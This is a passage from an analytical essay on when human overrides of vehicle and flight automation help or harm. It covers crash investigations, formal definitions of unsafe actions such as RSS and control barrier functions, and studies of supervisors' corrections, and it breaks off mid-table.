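Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, partly because the Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. The NTSB found that switching off these systems without fully replacing them removed a layer of protection. Uber made the systems available again after the crash.

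That left only the operator to brake in an emergency. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. By the same arithmetic, the UN's careful model driver could have stopped in about 55 m and so needed to see Herzberg about three seconds before impact, but the operator looked up too late for any driver to stop.

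The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of the same route. Bainbridge's argument predicts this kind of missed override, though boredom alone does not explain why the operator was looking at her phone.

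### Braking for nothing

Uber delayed its car's emergency braking because false alarms can also be dangerous. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason risks being hit from behind. In 2022 the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking with driver assistance on, though complaints alone don't establish a failure rate.

Robotaxis have injured the people who supervise them. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, describes workplace safety records obtained by TechCrunch that list at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025. Sudden braking and swerving caused whiplash and sprains. Zoox test drivers said their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026 after wrongly detecting something on the road. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test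 Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, one Waymo contractor reported 11 injuries in 2025, including one from an unexplained stop that kept a driver off work for more than 150 days.

One Waymo braked for children in its path, and the injured test driver needed 175 days off work. The automation may have been right to brake even though it hurt the driver, so the number of injuries does not measure the number of errors.

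A supervisor can do little about false braking. If the UN's model driver took 1.15 seconds to recognise it and press the accelerator, a car braking at up to 8 m/s² would already have lost about 7 m/s (15 mph). Pressing the accelerator might still prevent a collision from behind, but the occupants would already have been jolted. Being ready to override can also be dangerous. In another Waymo, the steering wheel spun suddenly and bent a test driver's hand until he heard a crack.

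### Driverless cars in a road closure

A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot take the wheel, so any correction has to come from outside the car. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

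Most human drivers would have understood what the patrol cars meant. The driverless cars made a mistake here even though IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that they crash less often than human drivers. A car can avoid common crashes very well and still fail in an unusual situation that a person finds easy.

The ban overrode a whole fleet. This kind of override suits an error that several cars make in the same way, because officials have days to decide rather than seconds. But if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often on the same roads, the ban may cause more injuries than it prevents. Whether it does depends on how safe the cars are on freeways, and a crash record that comes largely from city streets is not enough to determine that.

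### What the successful overrides shared

Four conditions separate most of the successes from the failures: independent information about the fault, time to act on it, a known way to disconnect the automation, and a safe state to return to.

| Case | Independent information | Time | Known way to disconnect | State to return to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Steady readings on other instruments | Two minutes before the first dive, and plenty of height | None | Level flight by hand |
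| Lufthansa 1829 | Sensor values that technicians read on the ground | 55 minutes | Not at first | Level flight on autopilot |
| Lion Air, earlier flight | The return of the problem when the captain restored power | Several nose-down movements | Yes | Level flight with manual trim |
| Lion Air 610 | Conflicting instruments, with no explanation | More than six minutes | Yes, but the crew did not use it | Level flight |
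| Ethiopian 302 | Conflicting instruments | Six minutes from take-off to crash | Yes | Nose trimmed down, with heavy control forces |
| Tempe | The view through the windscreen | 5.6 seconds at most | Yes, the brake pedal | A stationary car |

Time seems to be the most useful of the four because it can make up for a lack of the others. The Lufthansa crew at first had no known way to disconnect the protection, and they began by switching off the wrong unit. They had time to correct that mistake because they had height to spare and could hold the aircraft level.

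But extra time was not enough to save Lion Air 610, whose crew fought MCAS for longer than the whole Ethiopian flight lasted. The crew could see from their disagreeing instruments that something was wrong, but not what to switch off. Independent information helps most when it identifies the faulty part. The technicians in the Lufthansa case had the actual sensor values, while the alerts in the 737 MAX were mostly about side effects.

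Qantas 72 doesn't fit this pattern well because the crew survived even though they had no way to switch off the fault. The false commands were brief, and Airbus's system let the pilot fly normally between them. A fault that repeated every few seconds, as MCAS did, would have been much harder to survive without a way to switch it off.

These six cases cannot establish a rule. They are well known because people died or because investigators found the faults alarming, and another selection might show a different pattern.

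### Why successful overrides are hard to count

Accident files contain many failed overrides because crashes lead to investigations. When a pilot notices a fault, switches something off and lands on time, the record may be no more than a line in a maintenance log. After the successful Lion Air flight, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's summary of what he reported does not mention the cutout switches or the tail moving by itself. The aircraft took off again with the same fault and crashed.

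Investigators' files can greatly understate how often crews correct automation that has failed. Suppose that automation fails dangerously 10,000 times and crews correct 9,900 of the failures. Investigators write up all 100 crashes, but only one in 1,000 of the successful corrections. The file then holds 100 crashes and about 10 corrections, which suggests that crews succeed 9% of the time, when the true figure is 99%.

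Harmless mistakes also go unrecorded. A pilot who needlessly disconnects a working system in clear air usually causes no harm, and nobody investigates. So researchers cannot use accident files to estimate *h*, the chance that a person prevents harm, or *f*, the chance that a person overrides a safe action. Even crash counts depend on what people choose to report. IIHS examined 736 public-road crashes in which driving automation was engaged, and estimated that only 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to report them to the police.

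The joint government and industry group PARC/CAST estimated in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013) that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. The group drew on records from observers who sat in cockpits during routine flights.

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), by Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA, compares how often pilots manage malfunctions with how often human error contributes to accidents. Over ten years, airlines made about 244 million flights and had 388 accidents. If crews managed a malfunction on 20% of the flights, they did so nearly 49 million times. If human error contributed to 80% of the accidents, it played a part in about 310. On these assumptions, pilots handled roughly 157,000 malfunctions for every accident involving human error.

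The comparison corrects the impression that accident files give, but it does not mean that pilots prevented 157,000 crashes for each one they helped to cause. Most malfunctions are minor, and many have nothing to do with automation. Nobody has measured what share would have ended in an accident without the crew's action. If it was one in 10,000, crews prevented about 4,900 accidents in those ten years, or 16 for each of the 310 that involved human error. If it was one in a million, they prevented about 49, far fewer than the 310.

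The estimate also counts a malfunction as managed if the flight ended safely, whether or not the crew responded well. AirAsia 8501 would have counted as a success if it had landed before the fourth rudder fault.

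## Definitions of an unsafe action

NASA's comparison is based on how the crews' flights ended. A stricter test of what the crews did would give a different count. Measuring *p*, the share of events in which the machine acts unsafely, also requires a definition of "unsafely." Engineers and regulators judge actions by outcome, by rule, by margin, by whether the situation stays recoverable, and by comparison with a competent human. The same few seconds of driving can be safe under one definition and unsafe under another.

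### Four ways for an action to be unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a hazard analysis method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Analysts list the commands that each human or computer controller can give, then look for contexts in which a command could lead to a hazard. Leveson's *unsafe control actions* take four forms, which apply to both overrides and automation.

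| Form | Example from automation | Example from an override |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A car detects a pedestrian but does not brake | The driver does not brake either |
| Given when it creates a hazard | A car brakes hard on a motorway for nothing | A driver swerves away from debris into a lorry |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | A car waits a second before braking hard | A pilot pushes the controls before disconnecting the autopilot |
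| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A car releases the brakes while still closing on an obstacle | A driver steers round an obstacle, keeps turning and leaves the road |

None of these definitions requires a broken part. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) similarly distinguish functional safety, which concerns faults in hardware and software, from nominal safety, which concerns whether a car with no faults makes safe decisions. Their employer, Mobileye, makes driver-assistance systems.

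STPA is good at exposing omissions and bad timing, which a list of dangerous commands would leave out. But analysts must decide which situations are hazards before they start, so they need a definition of danger from outside STPA.

### Judging by outcome

By the simplest definition, an action was unsafe if harm followed. Insurers and courts start from harm because it is usually easy to establish. But whether harm follows can depend on luck. Suppose two drivers each look at a phone for four seconds on the same street, and one of them hits a child who steps out in front of the car. Only that driver acted unsafely by this definition, though both did the same thing.

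A driver cannot guarantee a good outcome either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it. They note that a car with traffic on every side has no such action available, because any of the surrounding cars could hit it. A car could avoid all such situations only by staying parked.

One repair is to judge the action by the harm it was likely to cause:

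expected harm = sum over all outcomes of (probability × severity)

The two drivers then count as equal. But nobody can observe these probabilities in a single event, and estimating them for rare accidents takes a great deal of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, or one per 30 million miles at 30 mph. An automated car with exactly that rate would still have about a 37% chance of covering 30 million miles without a fatal accident. To show that a car is 1,000 times safer, its makers would need about 30 billion miles, and they would have to start again after changing the planning software. The assumed human rate is higher than the American rate of roughly one road death per 80 million miles, but a lower rate would increase the mileage needed.

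Because crashes are rare, companies have also counted *disengagements*, the much more common cases in which a test driver takes over because the car was about to cause an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a company can keep the count low by testing on easy roads, and that near-accidents may not predict the rare, difficult cases. Studies of overrides face another problem, because if an action counts as unsafe whenever a person overrides it, no override can be classed as mistaken.

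Regulators sometimes act before harm occurs. Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the California Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" when it banned them from freeways.

### Judging by rule

Under the second definition, an action is unsafe if it breaks a law or takes a measured quantity past a set limit, such as a speed of 30 mph or the minimum height an F-16 pilot has selected. This is useful because a computer can check the rule while the vehicle is moving, and an investigator can check it afterwards from a log, without working out what would have happened otherwise.

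A driver can break a rule safely or obey it dangerously. Crossing a solid line on an empty road to avoid a child is plainly right, even though it is illegal in many places. Driving at the speed limit in thick fog may be legal but reckless. Rules can also conflict, as they did at Überlingen.

Legislators know that they cannot list every case, so the law also includes a general duty to take reasonable care. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to turn that duty into something a computer could check. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), starts from five rules:

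1. Leave enough room to avoid running into the car in front.
2. Never force your way into a gap that is too small.
3. Do not insist on right of way if another driver fails to yield it.
4. Drive cautiously where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

Under the third and fifth rules, a driver cannot rely entirely on being in the right. For example, a car with a green light still has to brake for one that has run a red. The model aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. This is a weaker goal than ensuring that the car is never in an accident.

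### Judging by margin

A third definition treats an action as unsafe if it leaves too little room or time. The usual measure on roads is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. It is easy to calculate but ignores how long the vehicle takes to slow down. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed,

available reaction time = time to collision − closing speed ÷ (2 × braking)

If a car that can brake at 8 m/s² is 30 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, its time to collision is 3 seconds and its driver has about 2.4 seconds to react. If the same car is travelling at 30 m/s and is 90 m from a stationary obstacle, the time to collision is again 3 seconds, but the driver has about 1.1 seconds to react.

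Time to collision also fails as a measure of danger when one car follows another too closely at the same speed. The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite, even if the gap is only 2 m.

RSS deals with this by asking what would happen if the car in front braked hard. The rear car is assumed to respond badly at first, speeding up throughout its response time, and then to brake only moderately. The safe distance is the gap that just prevents a collision in that case:

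safe distance = *v* × *ρ* + ½ × *a* × *ρ*² + (*v* + *a* × *ρ*)² ÷ (2 × *b*) − *w*² ÷ (2 × *B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here

- *v* and *w* are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time;
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- *b* is the least the rear car will then brake;
- *B* is the most the front car might brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

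Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with *a* at 2 m/s², *b* at 5 m/s² and *B* at 8 m/s². The columns differ only in response time.

| Part of the calculation | Machine responds in 0.2 s | Person responds in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while responding | 6 m | 47 m |
| Rear car's stopping distance after that | 92 m | 109 m |
| Front car's stopping distance, subtracted | 56 m | 56 m |
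| Safe distance | about 42 m | about 100 m |

A gap of 60 m is therefore safe while the machine is driving and unsafe once a person takes over, though neither car has changed speed or position. If the machine keeps a distance that is efficient for its own driving, the gap may be too short for any human to take over safely.

The unsafe classification assumes the worst case, so most takeovers classified this way end harmlessly. If the car in front did brake at 8 m/s², a driver who held a steady speed for 1.5 seconds and then braked just as hard would need a gap of only 45 m. A driver who braked at 5 m/s² after the same delay would need about 79 m and would hit the car in front.

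Designers could have the car widen the gap before it hands over control. If the car first slowed to 28 m/s, the safe distance for a human driver would fall to about 84 m, and the gap would take about 12 seconds to grow from 60 m to that distance. This is longer than the 7 seconds of warning common in takeover experiments, and the strategy would not help when the driver takes the wheel without being asked.

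Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the fault as failing to respond properly to an unsafe distance, not the unsafe distance itself, since another driver can create one by cutting in. The rear car may do anything within the acceleration limit during its response time, and must then brake by at least *b* until the distance is safe or it has stopped. They prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. Starting from a safe distance, they show that whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the required braking prevents a collision until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The same argument applies to each later dangerous moment.

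The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than *B*. If it could brake at 9 m/s² instead of 8, the machine would need about 48 m, and a car following at 42 m could hit it. Setting *B* very high removes that risk but makes the rule less useful. With *B* at infinity, which treats every car ahead as stationary, even the machine would need 98 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, and note that they could differ between machines and people because machines usually respond faster and can brake more effectively.

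The rule is hard to follow literally for a driver who has just taken over at 60 m. They would have to start braking at 5 m/s² within 1.5 seconds on an open motorway with no hazard ahead, and the driver behind might not expect it.

The formula also assumes that both cars are moving forwards. When cars approach each other head-on, both have to brake, so the safe distance includes both stopping distances. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which aims to formally verify the RSS rules, analyses the two situations separately and assumes that a car must stop before it switches between forward and reverse.

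### Judging by recoverability

Roboticists call a situation an *inevitable collision state* if every manoeuvre available from it ends in a collision. Under the fourth definition, an action is unsafe if it moves the vehicle into such a state from one where a collision was still avoidable. A car can pass very close to an obstacle and still be safe by this definition, but it may also be going too fast to avoid a collision even when the road around it is clear.

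The earlier stopping example shows the boundary. A car travelling at 30 m/s is 70 m from an obstacle, can brake at 8 m/s² and has no room to steer. Call the gap *s*, the speed *v* and the maximum braking *b*. The room left over after stopping is

*R* = *s* − *v*² ÷ (2 × *b*)

which here is about 14 m. The car can still stop as long as *R* is zero or more. Below zero, it will hit the obstacle whatever the driver does with the brakes.

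*R* is a simple example of a *barrier function*, a quantity that is zero or positive in every safe situation and negative outside them. A *control barrier function* is one that a controller can always keep from going negative. The controller does this by limiting how fast the quantity may fall, and the limit gets tighter as the quantity approaches zero. For the car, the rule might be that *R* may not fall faster than *k* × *R* per second, which requires

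braking ≥ *b* × (1 − *k* × *R* ÷ *v*)

The value of *k* determines how early the controller intervenes. With *k* at 1 per second, the car in the example has to brake at about 4.3 m/s² immediately. With *k* at 5, it need not brake until *R* has fallen to 6 m, about a quarter of a second later, but it then has to brake much more sharply. At *R* = 0, both versions require the full 8 m/s². A driver who is already braking harder than the formula requires will notice nothing, because the controller adds only the missing braking.

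Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, apply this idea to an Auto GCAS of their own design on a simulated F-16. Height above the ground is a poor barrier function by itself, because an aircraft 500 feet up in a steep dive may already be unable to pull up in time. Their version also accounts for how quickly the height is falling and how quickly the controls can change that rate. They adjust the equivalent of *k* to the aircraft's pitch, bank and speed. The controller needs only the aircraft's present state, whereas the Auto GCAS in service continually predicts an escape path.

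Recoverability is closer than the other definitions to what people mean by danger, but it depends on who has to recover. When fast automatic braking can still stop the car with 14 m to spare, the UN's careful driver can no longer stop in time, so taking over at that moment makes a collision inevitable.

The calculation also needs an assumption about how other drivers will behave. If they might do anything, recovery cannot be guaranteed from almost any situation on a motorway, for the same reason that no action there is absolutely safe.

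A more practical weakness is that the definition does not distinguish between actions once a collision is inevitable. Uber designed its test car in Tempe not to brake hard at that point. Under a strict test of recoverability, this was no worse than braking hard, although hard braking could have softened the impact. Designers who use this definition need a second one, based on severity, for when a collision can no longer be avoided.

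### When an intervention was needed

The same reasoning can show whether an automatic intervention was necessary. Engineers describe a ground-avoidance manoeuvre as free of nuisance if it is "timely and aggressive". Altunkaya and Özkol use a formal version from earlier research, with two conditions:

- The aircraft's lowest clearance over the terrain during the recovery exactly equals a buffer that the designers have set.
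- At least one control input stays at its maximum or minimum allowed value from the start of the recovery until that closest point.

Together, the conditions mean that the machine could not have waited any longer. Suppose the buffer is 150 feet.

| Lowest clearance | Pull during the recovery | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 400 feet | Full | Needless, because a later pull would also have worked |
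| 150 feet | Half | Needless, because the machine could have waited and pulled harder |
| 150 feet | Full | Needed |

In the second row, a gentle recovery that just clears the buffer looks well judged to an observer, but the pilot may know that a sharper pull would have worked later and so consider the intervention premature.

Altunkaya and Özkol's system avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated dives from random starting conditions, and they report no nuisance activations. But the simulations included no pilot who could have judged an activation unnecessary. Real recoveries would need some tolerance around the buffer, since wind and errors in the terrain map make an exact match impossible. And because the designers set the buffer, they can make a needless intervention count as necessary by choosing a larger one.

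The test is a bad standard for human overrides because most good driving would fail it. A driver who sees a queue of traffic 300 m ahead and brakes gently has intervened long before full braking was necessary, so the test would count braking then as needless. The test suits a machine meant to leave a capable pilot in control until the last moment.

### Judging against a competent human

Under the fifth definition, a machine's action is unsafe if it leads to a collision that a competent human driver would have avoided in the same situation. This definition appeals to regulators because it resembles the legal test of reasonable care and doesn't require machines to prevent accidents that nobody could have avoided.

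UN Regulation 157 uses a "competent and careful" driver model to separate collisions that an automated car should prevent from those it need not. The model driver needs 1.15 seconds to begin braking and then brakes at up to about 7.6 m/s². If a slower car cuts in and the closing speed is 10 m/s, this driver needs a gap of about 21 m when the risk first becomes apparent to avoid a collision. An automated car that crashes when the gap is 25 m has therefore done worse than the model driver, while a crash when the gap is 15 m counts as unpreventable.

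Yet a machine that responded in 0.2 seconds, with the same brakes, would need only about 12 m. It could have avoided the second crash, but under this definition its failure to do so would not count as unsafe. The standard may be low even for human drivers, given how the model compared with real drivers in the test by Olleja and colleagues.

Waymo's reference driver, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking elsewhere. NIEON's response time is not fixed, because it begins to react as events depart from what a driver would have expected. Judging the same crash against the two reference drivers can therefore lead to different conclusions.

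Both models describe how someone responds to a conflict that has already begun. They are much less useful for judging the decisions that lead up to one, such as whether to enter a junction or how to react to a police officer's gesture. Driverless cars have made some of their strangest mistakes in these situations.

An investigator can also use the machine as the reference driver and judge a human override against what the machine would have done. Logs and simulations make the machine's behavior easier to predict than a person's, provided that the investigator can run the same software on the same sensor data.

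### The San Diego crossing

On 17 November 2026, a driverless Waymo became stranded on trolley tracks near the County Center/Little Italy station in San Diego, with the crossing gates down and the warning lights flashing. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, says the car reversed through a gate arm to get clear, damaging the arm. A train was approaching, but there is no report that it hit the car.

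The entry draws on three press reports and does not link to any regulator's findings. Two local publications also refer to the event. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) mentions a video of the car on the tracks, and *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that transport officials called for more local control after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station. The Machine Record does not explain why the car stopped or give its distance from the train, so some of the verdicts below are provisional.

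| Definition | Stopping on the tracks | Reversing through the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Safe, since no train hit the car | Unsafe if a broken gate counts as harm |
| Rule | Unsafe if the car entered without room to clear the tracks | Unsafe, because the gate was closed |
| Margin | Unsafe, because the time to collision was running out | Safe for the train, but possibly not for anyone behind the car |
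| Recoverability | Safe, because the car still had a way out | Safe, because it left the train's path |
| Competent human | Probably unsafe, since a careful driver waits for room on the far side | Probably safe, since a trapped driver should do much the same |

No two rows give the same verdicts on both actions for the same reasons. Judging by outcome gets the case nearly backwards, because it excuses the stop, which created the danger, and condemns the reversal, which ended it. Judging by rule treats both as violations, although California's ban on driving through a closed gate is meant to keep people off the tracks. Rail-safety campaigns tell drivers trapped between the gates to drive through them, because the arms are built to break.

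The missing distance to the train matters most for working out how much time the car had to spare. If the train was 150 m away and travelling at 15 m/s, the car had 10 seconds. Reversing 8 m from a standstill at 1 m/s² takes 4 seconds, so the car could have waited up to 6 seconds before moving. If the train was 60 m away, the car had no time to spare.

Whether the car can recover depends on how the designers classify the gate. If the software treats a gate arm as an obstacle that the car must never touch, and the road ahead is blocked, the car on the tracks is already in an inevitable collision state. It will hit either the gate or the train, and the software can identify the gate as the better choice only by comparing the severity of the two collisions. Moving backwards is also risky. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that rolls backwards down a hill into the one behind, and they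 hold the rolling car responsible.

An earlier incident in Texas shows how much a judgment of safety can depend on which margin people measure. On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo stopped between a crossing arm and the tracks while a train passed. Waymo said the lights had only just begun to flash and the car could not have stopped before the arm without risking a rear-end collision, according to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*. In Newswav's *Terrifying moment Waymo stops between railway tracks and stop arm*, the company describes a controlled stop more than 2.5 m before the tracks, while the headline puts the train inches away. Both descriptions may be honest, since trains overhang the rails by almost a metre and a camera can make a gap look smaller.

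Newswav also reports that the car approached at 22 mph and began to slow about 13 m from the gate. Stopping within that distance would have taken braking of about 3.7 m/s², which is firm but less than half of what a car can manage on a dry road. The car could therefore have stopped short of the gate, and Waymo's defence depends on how close the traffic behind was. The company was weighing the safety margin behind the car against the margin in front, and a single threshold for either one would not have shown which mattered more.

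These disagreements matter to anyone who can override the car. If a remote worker in San Diego had seen the car about to reverse into a lowered gate and told it to stop, the worker would have prevented an obvious violation and some property damage but left the car in front of a train.

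## Judging a machine whose actions are hard to predict

A person supervising a machine often has a few seconds to decide whether an odd action is dangerous, and usually cannot see what prompted it. For example, reversing a car through a lowered crossing gate looks like a mistake even when it takes the car out of a train's path.

### Surprising and unsafe actions

An action can be surprising without being unsafe, or the reverse. Surprise depends on what the supervisor knows and expects, whereas safety depends on the vehicle and its surroundings, however one defines "unsafe".

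| | The supervisor expects it | The supervisor does not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The car stops at a red light | The car brakes hard on a road that looks clear, because its sensors have detected a child between two parked vans |
| Unsafe | The car follows other traffic past a school bus that is loading children | The car swerves towards a barrier after mistaking a shadow for an obstacle |

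A safe action that surprises people invites a harmful override, while an unsafe one that looks ordinary invites a missed override.

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Braking by that much removes at least seven-eighths of a car's energy. A supervisor who could not see past the SUV would have felt a violent stop for no visible reason, and pressing the accelerator would have made the impact worse. (Two federal agencies opened investigations into the crash. The car's speed beside a double-parked vehicle near a school may matter as much as its braking.)

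Paying closer attention would not have helped that supervisor, because the missing information was out of sight.

### How much a surprise should count

There is still a good argument for acting on surprise. Faulty sensors and software errors tend to produce odd behaviour, so a supervisor who knows how a machine normally behaves can often detect a fault without knowing its cause. On the first of the two Lion Air flights, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and switched off the trim motor without having heard of MCAS.

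The strength of this evidence depends on how often safe actions are surprising too. Let *p* again be the share of actions that are unsafe, *q* the chance that an unsafe action surprises the supervisor, and *r* the chance that a safe one does. The chance that a surprising action is unsafe is then

*p* × *q* ÷ (*p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × *r*)

Suppose that 80% of unsafe actions and 4% of safe ones are surprising. The table shows what happens over 10,000 actions.

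| Unsafe actions | Surprising and unsafe | Surprising but safe | Chance that a surprising action is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 396 | about 17% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 400 | about 2% |

With the worse machine, a surprise raises the chance of danger from 1% to 17%. That is enough reason for a driver to look around and hold a foot over the brake. Whether it justifies cancelling the action depends on how much harm a mistaken override does, as in the earlier inequality. With the better machine, 98% of surprises are harmless, although they startle the supervisor just as much.

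Experience with the machine should lower *r*, since people learn how it usually behaves. Experience helps less with rare events, which matter most, and a software update can suddenly change how the machine behaves.

### Danger to other road users

Unpredictable behaviour can also be dangerous in itself. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians anticipate one another, and a car that stops where nobody expects it to may cause a crash even if there was a good reason to stop.

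*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes every contact between a Waymo and anything else over 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, whereas rear-end collisions make up only 34% of police-reported crashes on comparable American roads.

The comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should, because Waymo's list includes light bumps that nobody would report to the police. Also, in eight of the 14 collisions, the Waymo was waiting or slowing gently for a signal or traffic, which should not surprise a driver behind. Four others fit the argument better, because the Waymo was stopped or nearly stopped at a right turn, waiting for a gap in the crossing traffic, and the driver behind may have assumed that it had gone.

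### Legible and predictable motion

Designers can reduce surprise by changing how a machine moves. The roboticists Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished two properties of motion that people tend to confuse, and *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) summarises their definitions. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, usually the most efficient path. It is *legible* if it lets an observer who does not know the goal quickly work it out.

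In their model, the observer assumes that the robot prefers cheap paths, where the cost might be distance or time. For each possible goal, let *w* be the cost the robot has already wasted if that is where it is going, compared with the cheapest path there. If the goals seemed equally likely at first, the observer's belief in each one is proportional to

e^(−*w*)

*SLOT-V* (2022) describes how a planner can use such a model to find the path an observer would most expect. It can also find a path that reaches the goal while making the alternatives look as unlikely as possible.

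Suppose a car is approaching a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting, and the car will either stop or carry on. The figures for how bad each outcome would be are invented.

| Approach so far | Waste if the car is going to stop | Waste if it is going to carry on | Pedestrian's belief that it will stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed, planning to brake late | 0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Brakes early and gently | 0.3 | 2.3 | 88% |

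A car that brakes early for a stop loses a little efficiency but makes it much more obvious that it is going to stop. A passenger who already knew about the stop might find the early braking odd. Motion can therefore become more legible, meaning that its goal is easier to infer, while becoming less predictable to someone who already knows the goal. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* cites a collaboration study in which people worked more fluidly with a robot arm when its motion was legible than when it was merely predictable.

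Making a machine's movements legible cannot prevent every mistaken override. Legible movement shows where the machine is going but not why, so a supervisor may see clearly that a car is about to stop and still think it should keep going. An emergency manoeuvre also leaves no time for the exaggerated early movements that show where the machine is heading.

### When supervisors step in

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how a robot's record and way of moving affect the person supervising it. Sixty people each watched a robot arm try 64 times to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour. They could push the arm to a different place whenever they thought it was going wrong.

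The robot was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts for half the participants and in 25% for the other half. Within each half, some people saw short, efficient paths, some saw legible ones, and some saw paths that first headed towards the wrong hole. Each of the six groups had ten people.

People supervising the good robot were more prone to unnecessary corrections, and people supervising the bad one more often withheld corrections that it needed. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the good robot too much and miss its errors, and would interrupt the bad robot unnecessarily. People also reacted to smaller deviations by the good robot than by the bad one, whether the motion was legible or efficient.

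In the override inequality, this would mean that *f*, the chance that a person overrides a safe action, rises as the machine improves. Overrides would then become harder to justify, both because the machine makes fewer errors and because people interrupt its safe actions more often.

Applying the result directly to cars would be rash. Even the good robot failed a quarter of the time, far too often for a car, and nobody was in danger. Fatigue may explain part of the finding, since the bad robot needed a physical push in 48 of 64 attempts. Participants also believed the robot was learning from them, so some may have corrected safe movements to teach it a better style.

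Wang and Zhou's recordings show a similar pattern, since takeovers were somewhat more likely when the car approached traffic faster than a person would have. People seem to react when the car does something they would not have done, and that action may or may not be dangerous.

### Replaying an event without the override

To estimate whether an override helped, an investigator can simulate the same event without it. Researchers call this a *counterfactual simulation*. Schwall and colleagues applied it to takeovers by the trained operators behind the wheel of Waymo's test cars in 2019.

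1. Start the simulation at the moment of the takeover, with the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data.
2. Let the driving software continue as if nobody had intervened.
3. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of anyone else.
4. If it does, replace that road user's recorded movements with a model of how they would have reacted to the simulated car.
5. If the two still touch, estimate how severe the impact would have been.

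The simulations produced 29 contacts. In 27 of them, the real operator had avoided contact by taking over. In the other two, a collision happened despite the takeover, but the simulated collision was moderately worse. Five of the 29 would probably have set off an airbag, and the researchers expected none to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. One involved a driver coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo stopped in its lane and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph.

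More than 99.9% of takeovers had no simulated contact. If that figure covers the same driving, Schwall and colleagues' data must include more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. Operators took over for many reasons, few of which had to do with safety, so the figure doesn't show that nearly all takeovers were mistakes. A takeover that changes nothing also does no harm.

The study was meant to assess the software. Assessing the operators would require counting both the contacts they prevented and the takeovers that caused a contact the software would have avoided, and the study does not separately count the second. The TCAS simulations counted both the near collisions that the system prevented and those it caused, so they could show whether it made flying safer overall.

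### Weak points of a replay

Schwall and colleagues give an example of how simulating an event without the human takeover depends on other people's reactions. A Waymo starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. Its operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind never has to brake. In a simulated replay without the takeover, the Waymo slows down, and the car behind follows its recorded path and drives through it. A real driver would have braked, so the simulation needs a model of that driver.

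Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 12 m apart, and the Waymo brakes to a stop at 6 m/s². The driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay.

| Assumed delay | Result of the replay |
|---|---|
| 0.75 s | The car behind stops with 0.75 m to spare |
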